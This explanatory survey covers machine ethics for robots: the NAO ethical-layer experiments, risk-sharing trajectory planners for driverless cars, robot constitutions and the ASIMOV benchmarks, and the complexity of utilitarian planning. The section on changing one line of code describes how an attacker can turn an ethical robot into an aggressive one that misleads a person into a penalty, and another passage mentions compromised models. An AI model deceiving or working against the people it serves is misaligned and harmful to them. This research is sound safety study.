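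### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the method to two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. The arena contained two small tables, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. One NAO stood in for a person and walked towards a table at up to 3 centimetres per second. The other could walk at up to 8 centimetres per second and had an "Ethical Layer" that checked its behaviour about once a second.

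The layer first inferred the stand-in's destination from the direction it was looking. It then considered up to five destinations for the rescuer: the two tables and three points along the stand-in's path, leaving out any the rescuer could not reach first. For each one, it simulated both robots walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other.

It scored the safety of each robot from the distance d, in metres, between that robot's predicted final position and the dangerous table:

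safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up 25 centimetres from the danger scores 0.5, and one a metre away scores nearly 1. A third number measures obedience: 1 if the rescuer carries out an order from the stand-in, −1 if it ignores one, and 0 if there is no order.

The layer combined these numbers using a threshold. If an action left the stand-in's safety at 0.75 or below, the action's score equalled that value. Above 0.75, the score depended instead on the rescuer's own safety and on whether it had obeyed. By the formula, a safety of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of about 36 centimetres. So a person who would stop 40 centimetres from the danger counted as safe enough, and keeping her two metres away did not raise the score.

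Vanderelst and Winfield wanted a robot that judged actions by their consequences, but they took its values from Asimov's three laws. In order of priority, a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself. They chose these laws because, unlike utilitarianism, the laws are explicitly about robots. They claimed no special status for them beyond this demonstration.

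The four experiments used the same code and differed only in the robots' goals, the orders and which table was dangerous. With no order and nobody at risk, the rescuer turned away from the dangerous table it had been heading for. It went to the dangerous table when the stand-in ordered it to. When the stand-in itself walked towards the danger, the rescuer cut across its path and came closer to the danger than the stand-in did. In the last experiment, the stand-in sent the rescuer to the safe table and then headed for the dangerous one. The rescuer stopped the stand-in before carrying out the order.

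These results show that a robot can use forecasts to follow ranked priorities. A utilitarian would object to the second result, because the rescuer walked into danger only on the strength of an order. Its score did not include any good that the order might do, so the robot would have risked damage for no benefit if the order had been a joke.

The same robot did no better than the e-pucks when two stand-ins were in danger. It switched from one stand-in to the other in three of five trials, and Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive" in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018). The Ethical Layer imposed an action only if that action's score beat the next best by at least 0.2, but this safeguard against needless switching was evidently not enough.

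Winfield also describes a version in which the rescuer calls out "danger!" If the stand-in replies "ok, understood", the rescuer reclassifies it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it walk on. This resembles the respect for a patient's refusal that Pontier and Hoorn had to add to their program. A warning can change how likely someone is to be hurt, but a utilitarian counts the injury just as much if she was warned.

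### Changing one line of code

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes a third series of experiments, which used the same forecasting method for very different purposes. Two NAO robots, the assistant and the stand-in, played a game in which one button brought a reward and the other a penalty. Only the assistant had information about which button was right. It could do nothing, or it could walk or point to either button. Its forecasts were based on the assumption that the stand-in would follow its advice.

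The program calculated how good each result would be for the stand-in, q(human), and for the assistant, q(robot). One line of code then turned these into the value the assistant maximised:

- ethical robot: q = q(human)
- competitive robot: q = q(robot)
- aggressive robot: q = −q(human)

The ethical robot waved its arms to direct the stand-in away from the wrong button. The competitive robot went to the right button itself, sometimes blocking the stand-in's way. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the stand-in headed for the right one, although this gained it nothing.

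Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is "hardly surprising". But because an attacker could change a robot's ethics so easily, they seriously doubt that anyone should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. They acknowledge that criminals can hack ordinary cars too, but think those are much harder to turn into weapons. Berreby and colleagues had separated values from forecasts so that critics could see which part to dispute, but this also lets an attacker see which line to change.

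Even the ethical setting is not utilitarian, because the robot considers only one person's interests. Vanderelst and Winfield introduce the experiment by imagining a robot with X-ray vision that helps its owner win a shell game against a swindler. Her winnings are the swindler's losses, which the robot ignores. We may not mind that when the loser is a swindler, but a robot that gave the same help in a friendly card game would be cheating for its owner.

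Researchers in the field make limited claims for this work. Bremner, Dennis, Winfield and colleagues write in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that most ethical reasoning systems had got no further than "initial proofs of principle". A comment quoted by Robohub seems fair in saying that Winfield's robot attends to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than saying that it chooses the right action all things considered.

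### Sharing out risk on the road

Driverless cars rarely face a choice as stark as which of two people to save from a hole, but they constantly affect how much risk each person on the road bears. A car that passes close to a cyclist to keep away from a lorry moves some risk from its passenger to the cyclist. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp describe software that makes this distribution of risk explicit.

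At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the car. For each path and each road user, it estimates the probability p of a collision and the harm H that the collision would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The risk that a path poses to a person is the highest value of p × H along it.

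Harm depends mainly on how suddenly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, the planner calculates

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a car of 1,500 kilograms travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle. Her speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second, and the car's by less than 0.6. Curves fitted to American crash records then convert this change into a number between 0 and 1, based on the probability of a serious injury. There is one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The planner deliberately ignores age, gender and quality of life, and does not rank death against lifelong disability.

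This avoids some of the difficulties Cloos had with vital signs, because the planner doesn't have to estimate how well a person's life is going. It also means the planner measures only one part of well-being. Late arrival and an uncomfortable ride enter the calculation as separate penalties.

The planner first applies a limit, the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it, the car stays behind them, and it may break the limit only if every available path does so. The limit cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Among the acceptable paths, the car takes the one with the lowest total cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If no acceptable path exists, only risk counts. Four principles make up the cost of risk:

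- The **Bayes principle** adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as the utilitarian part.
- The **equality principle** takes the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The **maximin principle** takes the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The **responsibility principle** reduces the weight of a person's risk in the Bayes term if she is responsible for the danger.

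The designer gives each of the first three a weight. An example with invented figures shows how two of them, the Bayes and equality terms, can conflict. On one path, the car's passenger has a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a cyclist has a risk of 5 in 10,000. On another, both have a risk of 3.5 in 10,000. Over 10,000 such encounters, the expected number of serious injuries is 6 on the first path and 7 on the second, so a utilitarian car takes the first. Adding the equality term with the same weight gives the first path a score of 3 + 4 = 7 and the second a score of 3.5 + 0 = 3.5, in units of 1 in 10,000. The planner then takes the second path, accepting one more expected injury to distribute the risk more fairly.

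Many people would accept that trade, but the equality term can also favour a path that is much harder to defend. Suppose the only alternative to the first path gives both people a risk of 5.5 in 10,000. It is worse for both the passenger and the cyclist, yet its total is 5.5, lower than the first path's 7, so these two terms alone would favour it. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. With these figures, the planner chooses the first path only if the equality term has less than about 0.6 times the weight of the Bayes term.

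The maximin term gives priority to the person who could suffer the worst injury, who may not be the person with the highest risk. A possible harm of 0.5 is a thousand times as large as a risk of 5 in 10,000, so the term could easily outweigh the others. Geisslinger and colleagues reduce the term by raising the harm to a power. In this example, the power would have to be about 11 to make the two numbers equal.

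Even the Bayes term departs from utilitarianism when the car weighs risk against time. The term divides each path's total risk by the number of road users. This does not affect comparisons of risk alone, but it makes each person's risk count for less against delay as the number of road users grows, because the penalty for delay is not divided. If a path puts only one pedestrian at risk, at 0.01, it adds 0.005 to the term when there are two road users and 0.0005 when there are twenty. Based on this term alone, the car would endanger her more readily to save time on a crowded street than on a quiet one. A plain sum would give her risk the same weight on both streets.

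The responsibility principle breaks with the utilitarian rule that everyone counts equally. If a pedestrian runs out against the lights and the planner assigns her a responsibility of 0.5, the Bayes term counts her risk at half its value. Drivers also receive a small share of responsibility because heavy vehicles bring danger to the road. A utilitarian could still defend the principle by its effects. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that people will step out in front of driverless cars, knowing the cars will stop, and giving less weight to their risk might discourage them. But this would discourage only people who know about the rule, and the rule would apply equally to a frightened child who doesn't.

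### What the driving simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

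The comparison used the hundred highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner put much less risk on other people than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists. It moved some risk onto the car, but the car's risk stayed at a similar level, and the risk to others fell by more than the car's rose.

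This is good evidence that a car can protect others with little added risk to its passengers. But the risks were calculated with the same formulas that the ethical planner used to minimise them, so we should expect it to score well. The simulated accidents are a more independent check. There the advantage was less clear, because the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users as a whole. Accidents were rare even in 2,000 scenarios, so this comparison is based on few cases.

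Also, none of the three planners was purely utilitarian. The results therefore show the benefit of counting other people's risks, but not whether equality and maximin improve on a simple sum, or how much they reduce total safety. A fourth run with only the Bayes term would have helped answer these questions.

### Robots with written constitutions

In 2009 a roboticist explained why nobody could build Asimov's laws into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A robot that uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text, can now take rules in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a project at Google DeepMind, calls a list of such rules a constitution. The designer puts it at the start of every request to the model.

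The researchers generated most of their constitutions from pictures. One model looked at an ordinary scene from a home or office and suggested a dangerous change, such as putting a chainsaw on the table. Another model edited the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, and rules to exclude the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Other software combined the rules into constitutions of various lengths, including one of 306 lines.

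The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions that test whether a model recognises dangerous or otherwise undesirable instructions. The questions came from edited pictures, the records of about 100 American hospital emergency departments, moral dilemmas and science fiction. In one question, a school caretaker has just mopped the hallway and must decide whether to leave without putting up warning signs. The model answers whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the percentage of answers that match the judgement of human voters.

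The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3% agreement with human verdicts, higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution. The score counts all mistakes equally, so a model loses as much for allowing a robot to tip a wine glass as for allowing it to crush a child's finger. A utilitarian test would weight each mistake by the harm it was likely to cause.

Neither the constitutions nor the benchmark adds up well-being. One generated constitution tells the robot to prioritise "the safety and well-being of humans and other living beings" but does not explain how to compare one person's well-being with another's. Consequences are considered mainly when the rules are written. To improve a rule, a language model invents a case in which the rule gives a bad result, proposes an amendment, and repeats this until it finds no more such cases. When Sermanet and colleagues applied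 this method to Asimov's First Law, one case was a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amendment introduced the idea of minimising harm. Such amendments raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

The process resembles rule utilitarianism, except that it tests a rule by whether people approve of the results rather than by how much good the rule does. Sermanet and colleagues also discuss very short constitutions, even something like "do what's best for humanity", which is close to the single rule behind the collapse objection to rule utilitarianism. They found that long, detailed constitutions held up better when an attacker had compromised the underlying model. A short constitution leaves nearly everything to the model's judgement, so it works only if that judgement is good. This gives engineers a practical reason to prefer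 a list of rules even if a single principle is correct in theory.

Sermanet and colleagues demonstrated that a robot guided by a constitution can refuse an instruction, but their benchmark consists of questions and answers. It tests whether a model recognises danger, not whether it chooses well when every option is dangerous.

### Recognising danger before it is too late

A later version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests skills closer to those a robot needs in an emergency. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes its three parts. In the first, a model must judge how likely an injury is and how severe it would be. The second tests whether the model obeys the limits of a particular robot body, for example by pointing only to objects that the robot may handle. In the third, the model is shown a video of an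 accident and must identify the last moment when someone could have prevented it.

The trajectory planner multiplies probability by severity to get a risk. A model that estimated both accurately could supply the numbers for a utilitarian calculation, but the benchmark does not test whether it can add them up across several people or choose whom to protect. The video question is closer to Winfield's experiments, because a rescuer also has to estimate how long it can wait.

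*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, summarises the results as three gaps. Models did better with text than with video or action. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Smaller models, which can run on the robot itself, scored lower than large models running in data centres. The last gap matters most for decisions in the moment, because a rescue robot that has lost its radio link has only the smaller model. Sermanet and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in the first benchmark, where asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers but required more computing.

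Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released its Gemini Robotics 2 model on 30 July 2026. *ARC* considers this test necessary but not sufficient, because testing a model does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

Answering questions about a video is still easier than acting while the scene changes. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models in a simulated city where pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while the model works out its next action. If a model takes three seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second will have moved more than four metres by the time the robot acts, so an action that was safe when the model began may make the robot hit her.

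The models completed most of their tasks, but in the hardest setting only 0.7% of episodes passed without a safety event. A test that recorded only task completion would have missed almost all of these events. Winfield's e-pucks could update their forecasts twice a second because their world contained only one hole and a few robots. The newer models can interpret a busy street, but Xu and colleagues found that the time they take is itself dangerous.

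The failures probably had other causes besides slowness. Xu and colleagues also used the simulator for offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded episodes. This training substantially reduced collisions with people while keeping task completion high. Like the first e-puck trial, it demonstrates harm avoidance, but the robot does not have to decide whose safety should come first.

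## Can a robot work out the best outcome before it must act?

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser objected that no machine could use utilitarianism to make real decisions in real time. As Cloos paraphrases them, the machine would have to calculate all the consequences of every act, for everyone affected, for all time. Allen repeated the point in an interview in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), saying that even with perfect information there is not "enough time in the world" to compute every consequence of an action.

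### Does Cloos's reply help an engineer?

Cloos answered, much as Bales had, that the objection mistakes a criterion of rightness for a decision procedure. This defends the theory but helps an engineer less, because she still has to write a procedure for the robot to run. Cloos chose maximising expected utility, which also requires the robot to forecast and compare the results of its options. The robot no longer has to know what will actually happen, but it may have just as many possibilities to work through.

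The reply does allow the engineer to use a faster procedure. If tossing a coin does more good than a slow survey, as it did in the collapsed building, a utilitarian should approve of the coin. But the engineer can't work out from the criterion alone which procedure will do the most good. She has to estimate that from simulations and trials, though she can do so in advance, with more time and larger computers than the robot will have.

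Cloos concedes that the number of possible emergencies and injuries is exponential, and that nobody could hope to start with a robot that considers them all. He therefore limited the first Utilibot to three chores, one user and a building full of sensors. These limits make the calculation feasible, and how strict they must be depends on how fast the possibilities multiply.

### Counting sequences and counting states

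Suppose a robot can do any of ten things at each step and plans twenty steps ahead. It has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion sequences a second. A computer a thousand times faster would need just over three years, but planning three more steps ahead would bring the time back to 3,200 years. These figures assume that every action has one certain result. If each action could turn out in either of two ways, there would be 20²⁰ possible histories, and checking them at the original speed would take about 3.3 billion years.

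Twenty steps may not be a long time. Winfield's e-puck robots made two decisions a second, so twenty steps took ten seconds, the period that their consequence engine simulated. The engine assumed that the rescuer would keep driving towards one place for all ten seconds. This reduced the number of forecasts from 30²⁰ to about thirty, but it also caused the rescuer's dithering.

A Markov decision process, the kind of model the Utilibot's planner uses, avoids listing sequences in a better way. Many sequences lead to the same state, and the model ignores how the robot got there, so the best way to continue is the same for all of them. The planner can solve each state once and reuse the answer. It works backwards from the end. With no steps left, a state is worth only its own reward. With n steps left, its value is

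V(s, n) = R(s) + the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′, n − 1)

where R is again the reward and T the probability of reaching s′. With 1,000 states, ten actions and twenty steps, the planner evaluates 200,000 combinations of state, action and step. Even if every action could lead to any of the 1,000 states, that makes 200 million multiplications, or a fifth of a second at a billion a second.

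The saving depends on having few states, but the number of states also grows quickly as the designer adds facts. Suppose the designer describes a house by forty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the floor is wet and whether the owner is asleep. Each fact doubles the number of possible states, so forty give 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹². Just checking ten actions in every state would take the same computer three hours for each step of the plan, and storing an eight-byte value for each state would take almost nine terabytes. Moral facts increase the number in the same way. If the robot has to remember whether it made a promise to each of ten people, there are 1,024 times as many states. A planner can skip states it cannot reach from the present one, which often, but not always, helps a great deal.

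### How hard is planning in general?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Finding the best policy is tractable when the robot can always observe its state and the designer lists the states one by one. But if the designer instead describes the states using forty true-or-false facts, there are about a trillion possible states, and the number of steps can grow with the number of states rather than the length of the description.

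Planning from such a description is PSPACE-complete, even when the result of every action is certain. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nearly all experts believe that no efficient algorithm exists for them.

Partial observation makes planning harder still, because the best action may depend on everything the robot has seen so far. A plan has to specify what to do after each possible series of observations. Suppose the robot chooses from ten actions at each step, and a sensor gives one of two readings after every action. A twenty-step plan has to cover just over a million situations, so the number of possible plans has more than a million digits. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that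 this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete even when the designer lists the states one by one and limits the number of steps.

Omid Madani and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable when the plan has no final step, meaning that no algorithm can find the best plan in every such case, however much time and memory it has. Planning without a final step is probably the closest formal counterpart to requiring a utilitarian robot to consider consequences for all time.

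All these results concern the worst case. They mean that every algorithm will be impractically slow on some problems, but a household robot may never meet those problems. Many real problems have a structure that a planner can exploit. For example, the Utilibot estimates its owner's health with a Bayesian network, and calculating exact probabilities in such a network is intractable in general. But if forty yes-or-no facts form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before, the calculation takes about 160 steps instead of a trillion. A designer can simplify a network to gain this speed, at the risk of removing a dependency that matters.

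### Which moral questions are hard to compute?

So far the difficulty has come from planning itself, whatever the plan is for. Several researchers have asked whether some moral theories make a robot's task harder than others. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three theories and analysed how long each condition takes to check. Hedonism was easier to check than consequentialism and deontology, the view that an act is right if it conforms to duty. Consequentialism and deontology fell into equivalent complexity classes, and both require exponential time in the worst case, according to Stenseke and Balkenius in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*.

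In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) studied the narrower question of whether a finished plan is permissible. How hard this is to check depends on what has to be ruled out.

| Principle | What the checker must establish | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | No action in the plan is bad in itself | Tractable |
| Do no harm | No harm in the outcome would disappear if the robot skipped some of its actions | co-NP-complete |
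| Asimov's first law | No other plan would prevent any harm in the outcome | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan would lead to a better outcome | PSPACE-complete |

The robot can check a plan against duty by reading through its actions once. To check that the plan does no harm, it may have to test what happens when each possible group of actions is left out, and a plan with thirty actions has over a billion such groups. This check is "co-NP-complete", which means roughly that whenever a plan fails there is a short proof, here the list of actions to skip, but finding it can take exponential time. Under utilitarianism, the proof that a plan fails is a better plan, which could have so many steps that the robot would never finish writing it down.

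Checking an action against Asimov's first law is as hard as checking it against utilitarianism, because a robot that must not allow harm has to consider every other action it could take. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore did not make the general problem easier by replacing utilitarianism with Asimov's laws, although their own robot compared at most five destinations.

Lindner and colleagues also analysed the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. Applying it is co-NP-complete too. One of its conditions requires only that total utility be positive, which a computer can check by adding up the final outcome. Much of utilitarianism's difficulty therefore comes from requiring the best outcome instead of a good one.

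Stenseke and Balkenius describe the findings about duty as conflicting, because Reynolds found it as hard to compute as consequentialism, while Lindner and colleagues found it easy. The two analyses may concern different problems. Lindner and colleagues assume that the designer has already labelled every action as good, bad or neutral. In their version of the footbridge case, in which someone can stop a runaway tram by pushing a man in front of it, the action "push" has the value −1 from the start. A real robot would have to recognise that a movement of its arm counts as pushing somebody, and their analysis leaves out this step.

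The doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) analyses more broadly how computing resources limit ethical decisions. It identifies three sources of difficulty for a consequentialist machine: choosing which actions to combine, working out what causes what, and deciding in a changing world that the machine can only partly observe. Choosing a combination is hard even with an oracle that instantly gives the value of any set of actions. If a robot can do or skip each of thirty jobs, and doing one can change the value of another, it has to query the oracle over a billion times to be sure of the best set, and many more times if the order also matters. This supports Allen's claim that perfect information would not be enough.

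A care robot could easily face another hard problem, which is how to divide its attention among more patients than it can attend to at once when their conditions keep changing while it is elsewhere. Stenseke illustrates this with a kindergarten that has more restless children than babysitters. Finding the best division is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and no tractable algorithm is likely to guarantee even a solution close to the best. Using rules instead does not always avoid the difficulty, because many of the logics that researchers use to reason about obligation and permission are also intractable.

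Stenseke concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible. Given the usual assumptions of computer science, that seems right. But the argument would apply to any agent that has to compute its decisions, perhaps including people. It also does not show how far a machine would fall short of perfection.

### The time cost of three algorithms

Stenseke and Balkenius measured the cost of moral decisions in a small simulation. Their environment had ten situations, each with several possible actions. Every action had a fixed value, which they drew at random from the whole numbers between −40 and +40, and an algorithm could learn this value only by performing the action. They tested three algorithms over 300 decisions each:

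- **ConsExplore** tries every action in a situation and remembers the values. After that, it compares all of them each time and performs the best.
- **ConsExploit** performs the first action that it knows to have a positive value, and tries new ones only until it finds one.
- **ConsExploreDeo** explores in the same way as ConsExplore, but then saves the best action as a rule for that situation and follows the rule from then on.

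The researchers measured computation by counting the steps each algorithm took before it stopped, so that the result would not depend on the computer's speed. All three algorithms began to stabilize after about 100 decisions. ConsExplore reached the best values available, but it kept making the full comparison every time. ConsExploit was much faster but reached only satisfactory values. ConsExploreDeo reached the best values in about a twentieth of the steps ConsExplore took.

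None of the three is purely deontological, so the experiment cannot show that following duties takes less computation than weighing consequences. ConsExploreDeo derives its rules from consequentialist comparisons and saves time by storing the answers instead of working them out again. The time saved probably depends on the set-up, since comparing fifty actions takes longer than comparing five, while looking up a rule takes the same time either way. The rules also stay correct only because the same ten situations keep coming back with the same values. In the house with forty facts, a robot could face a trillion different situations and would rarely meet exactly the same one twice, so it would need a way to identify which differences it can ignore.

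Learning by trial is a more serious problem. An action worth −40 might kill somebody, and ConsExplore has to perform it once to find out. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this strategy only where no action has a devastating consequence. They also warn that moral reasoning may take an insignificant share of the resources a robot needs. A driverless car with specialised sensors and long training might need almost no time to settle a dilemma, because most of the work was done during training.

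### What the robot cannot perceive

A faster processor does not help a robot that lacks the relevant information. Cloos points out that a home is only partially observable to a robot, so its sensors will miss some of the information relevant to a choice. A robot without a gas sensor may plan perfectly from the information it has and still cause an explosion when it lights the stove.

A planner can allow for a gap in its knowledge if the designer knew about the gap. Suppose the robot puts the chance of a gas leak at 2%, and values a cup of tea at 5, an explosion at −1000 and the trouble of airing the kitchen first at −1. Lighting the stove at once has an expected value of about −15. Airing the kitchen first has an expected value of 4, assuming this removes the danger, so the robot opens a window. But if the designer never thought of gas, the model has no state for a leak, and the robot will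 not open the window to prevent an explosion, however long it plans.

Allen makes a related distinction between closed and open environments. In a closed environment, designers may be able to anticipate every situation and specify the right response. In an open one, the machine has to detect the morally relevant features itself, and in 2010 he knew of few projects that tried to give machines this ability. He suggested that machines could use people's emotional reactions as one source of information. A robot that makes somebody angry or sad should reconsider what it is doing, though it should not always give way.

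### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even with perfect sensors, a robot would not know the distant effects of its acts, and neither would anyone else. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves consequentialists clueless about which acts are right. Almost anything we do slightly changes the timing of other people's lives, and a slight change can determine which child a couple conceives. That child may have children, so the effects spread for as long as there are people. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, which seems plainly right, but she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. If the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, we can learn very little from them about whether the total is good.

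The usual reply appeals to expected consequences. The rescue robot expected to save 0.3 more lives by going to the group of three. It has no reason to think that their descendants will be better or worse people than the lone victim's, so the unknown effects cancel out and it should go to the group. Lenman doubts that we may treat possibilities as equally likely just because we know nothing about them. In 2016, Hilary Greaves defended the reply for cases in which the unknown effects are symmetrical, but she thought it failed where we have particular reasons to expect large distant effects in both directions and cannot say how to weigh them. The rescue may be such a case, because saving three people instead of one probably leads to a slightly larger population later, and philosophers disagree about whether that is good.

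Others have replied that the effects of an act fade over time. This may be true of moving a chair in an empty house, but it is hard to believe of acts that affect who is born. Some consequentialists accept that we cannot know which acts are right but insist that the theory still gives the correct criterion of rightness, which leaves the engineer in the same position as Cloos's reply did. Other theories share the problem if they include a duty to do good, as Ross's does, unless they hold that an agent is responsible only for what she could foresee.

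A human rescuer knows as little about the next century as the robot does, so cluelessness about long-term effects is no reason to prefer the human. Where the unknown effects cancel out, the robot loses nothing in expectation by ignoring them. This makes its task easier, because it has to plan only as far ahead as it can predict some difference between its options.

### Accepting an approximate answer

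Engineers usually deal with intractable planning problems by accepting a plan that may not be the best. One method is sampling, in which the robot simulates a plan many times, with different chance events each time, and averages the results. For a single plan, the accuracy of the average depends on the number of simulations and how much the results vary, but not on the number of states, so the method still works with forty facts.

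The robot loses certainty that its estimate is close to the truth. In the invented mopping example, the owner had a 1.5% chance of a fall worth −400, and a clean floor was worth 5, so the robot should have left the floor alone. If it simulates 100 afternoons, each simulated fall adds 4 to its estimate of the expected harm, so it needs at least two to decide against mopping. In about 56% of attempts, it will see one or none and mop. With 10,000 simulations, it makes this mistake only about 2% of the time. But at the speed of Winfield's engine, sixty forecasts a second, 10,000 simulations would take nearly three minutes.

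Rare disasters are particularly easy to miss. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, a robot that runs 1,000 simulations has a 90% chance of never encountering it. The robot will then plan as if the disaster could not happen.

Another method is to look only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. With ten actions and six steps instead of twenty, there are a million sequences, which the computer can compare in a thousandth of a second. However, this method gives no guarantee about what happens after the sixth step. Lindner and colleagues describe the extreme case, a utilitarian who judges each action by itself and so rejects any that lowers utility now, even if a much larger gain later depends on it. A rescue robot of this kind would never stop to prop up a beam before reaching for the people underneath. Designers can add an estimate of how good the situation is at the last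 step, but the plan's reliability then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

A designer can recover a guarantee by discounting later rewards, so that those beyond the planning horizon provably make little difference to the total. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, an injury an hour from now counts for about 55% as much as an injury now, and the same injury a day from now counts for less than a millionth as much. Classic utilitarians give equal weight to equal well-being whenever it occurs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the total they want to maximize.

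A third approach is an anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer ready whenever the robot stops it and tends to improve that answer the longer it runs. It might start with the option that a simple rule recommends, simulate alternatives, and switch when one looks better. This suits decisions in the moment because the robot always has an action ready at the deadline. But the algorithm usually gives no measure of how far its answer is from the best one. After one second, the best option it has found may be to try to rescue the lone victim, with 0.9 expected lives saved. After two, it may be to try to rescue the group, with 1.2. Someone also has to decide how long the robot should keep computing while the victims run out of air, which is one of the questions studied in the theory of bounded optimality.

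A method can work very well without a guarantee of finding the best outcome. Some programs play Go better than any person by combining sampling with learned estimates of how good a position is, although the game has far more positions than a computer could list. But such a program is given the exact rules and the state of the whole board, and it can lose millions of practice games without hurting anyone.

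## What should a robot do when it cannot calculate everything?

A designer who gives up the guarantee of finding the best outcome still has to choose among imperfect methods. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued that designers should make this choice by looking for the best program a machine can run rather than the best action it could take.

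### The best program for a given machine

The older standard is perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed so far. Russell and Subramanian express this as a choice among agent functions. An agent function, f, specifies what the agent does after every possible series of observations:

f(opt) = the f that maximises V(f, E)

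Here E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with its probability, and V is the expected utility of everything that happens in them. The function f(opt) is a mathematical description, so it takes no time to run, but a real program takes time, and outside trivial environments no program can respond as quickly as f(opt) requires.

Researchers in artificial intelligence therefore often settled for programs that eventually reach the choice that would have been right when they started. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules.

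Bounded optimality restricts the choice to programs the machine can run:

l(opt) = the l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E)

M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l in the environments E. V already accounts for the time spent calculating, because what happens while the program runs affects the utility. If people die during a long calculation, for example, the program's utility is lower.

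At least one program must satisfy this definition, because a computer's memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. For eight megabytes, that number has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian admit that they are "not yet ready" to identify the best program for chess. A designer who accepts their standard may have no practical way to find a program that meets it.

A utilitarian can adopt this standard by letting V measure total well-being. She would then judge the robot's program by how well it performs across all the situations it is likely to meet, so a bounded-optimal robot may sometimes act wrongly by the act-utilitarian criterion. Russell and Subramanian compare this shift from acts to programs to the shift from act to rule utilitarianism, though they point out that philosophers made the latter for reasons unrelated to computing.

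If a robot's processor is slow enough, its best program might be a single instruction to go to the largest group within fifty metres. That might no longer be the best program with a faster processor or in a different kind of disaster.

Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best in some simple cases. Their example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several procedures for reading addresses, and the designer knows how long each takes and how good its results are on average. If the deadline is fixed and known, the best program runs only the most accurate procedure that can finish in time. If the result loses a fixed amount of value every second, the best program runs the procedure whose result is worth the most after subtracting that loss.

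It is harder to choose when nobody knows when the deadline will come. Suppose a rescue robot has a quick rule, which takes one second and saves 0.9 lives on average, and a simulation, which takes five seconds and saves 1.2. A wall will start to give way at some moment in the next ten seconds, with every moment equally likely, and the robot must act as soon as it hears the wall move. If it has no answer by then, it saves nobody. Russell and Subramanian's formula gives these values:

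- quick rule only: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- simulation only: 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6
- quick rule, then simulation: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 1.2) = 0.93

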